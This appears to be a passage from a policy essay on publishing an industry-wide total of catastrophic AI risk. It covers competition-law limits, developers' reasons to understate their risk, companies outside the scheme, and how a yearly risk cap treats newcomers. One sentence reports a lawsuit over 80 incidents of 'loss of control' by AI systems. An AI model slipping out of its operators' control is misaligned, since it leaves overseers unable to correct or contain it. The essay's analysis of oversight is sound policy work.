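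His argument has some force, but it applies more to the evidence behind a total than to the total itself. A yearly range for the whole industry would reveal little about how anyone trains a model. A second team with full access could check the calculation in private and publish whether it agreed.

Competition law constrains the Frontier Model Forum more than it would a regulator. If rival companies agreed to delay releases whenever the total rose, the authorities might treat this as a cartel restricting supply. Even exchanging information could create legal problems if it revealed the companies' plans. Until 2023, US agencies had guidance, originally for health care, that treated an exchange as generally safe if a third party collected the data, the data were more than three months old, and each published figure combined at least five firms, none contributing more than a quarter. Frontier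 AI has so few large developers that one could easily account for more than a quarter of the total risk, which would exceed that limit.

A published number may also look more certain than it is. Journalists might report only the middle of a range of 0.3% to 3%, and a company might treat any total below 1% as permission to proceed. Developers also have reasons to give low estimates. California sued OpenAI in November over what its attorney general called 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and a company in that position is unlikely to volunteer a high estimate of the danger it poses. An independent keeper should therefore be able to revise developers' figures, and the ranges should stay wide until better evidence justifies narrowing them.

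Some developers will remain outside any scheme, including foreign companies and small ones below the revenue thresholds. The keeper could still estimate their risk from public tests and include it in the total with a wide margin. But if the rules applied only to participants, stricter safeguards might push some users towards less careful companies. The published total would need to account for this, because risk could rise elsewhere by more than it fell among participants.

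An industry-wide limit may be hardest to justify when it excludes a newcomer because of risks that others created. Suppose the limit is a yearly risk of 1% and three companies each pose 0.3%. Their total is about 0.9% if the risks are independent. A fourth company posing only 0.2% would raise the total to about 1.1%, so a regulator that simply refused the last applicant would exclude the safest of the four.

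Pesticide regulators face a similar problem when what they call the "risk cup" is full. A manufacturer can sometimes make room for a new use by giving up an old one, but a new AI company has no old models to withdraw. Its established competitors might keep old models in service to leave it less room. If all four companies instead cut their risk by a tenth, the total would be just under 1% and the newcomer could enter. Requiring more safeguards from every developer when the total rises would therefore be fairer to newcomers than blocking whichever release comes next.
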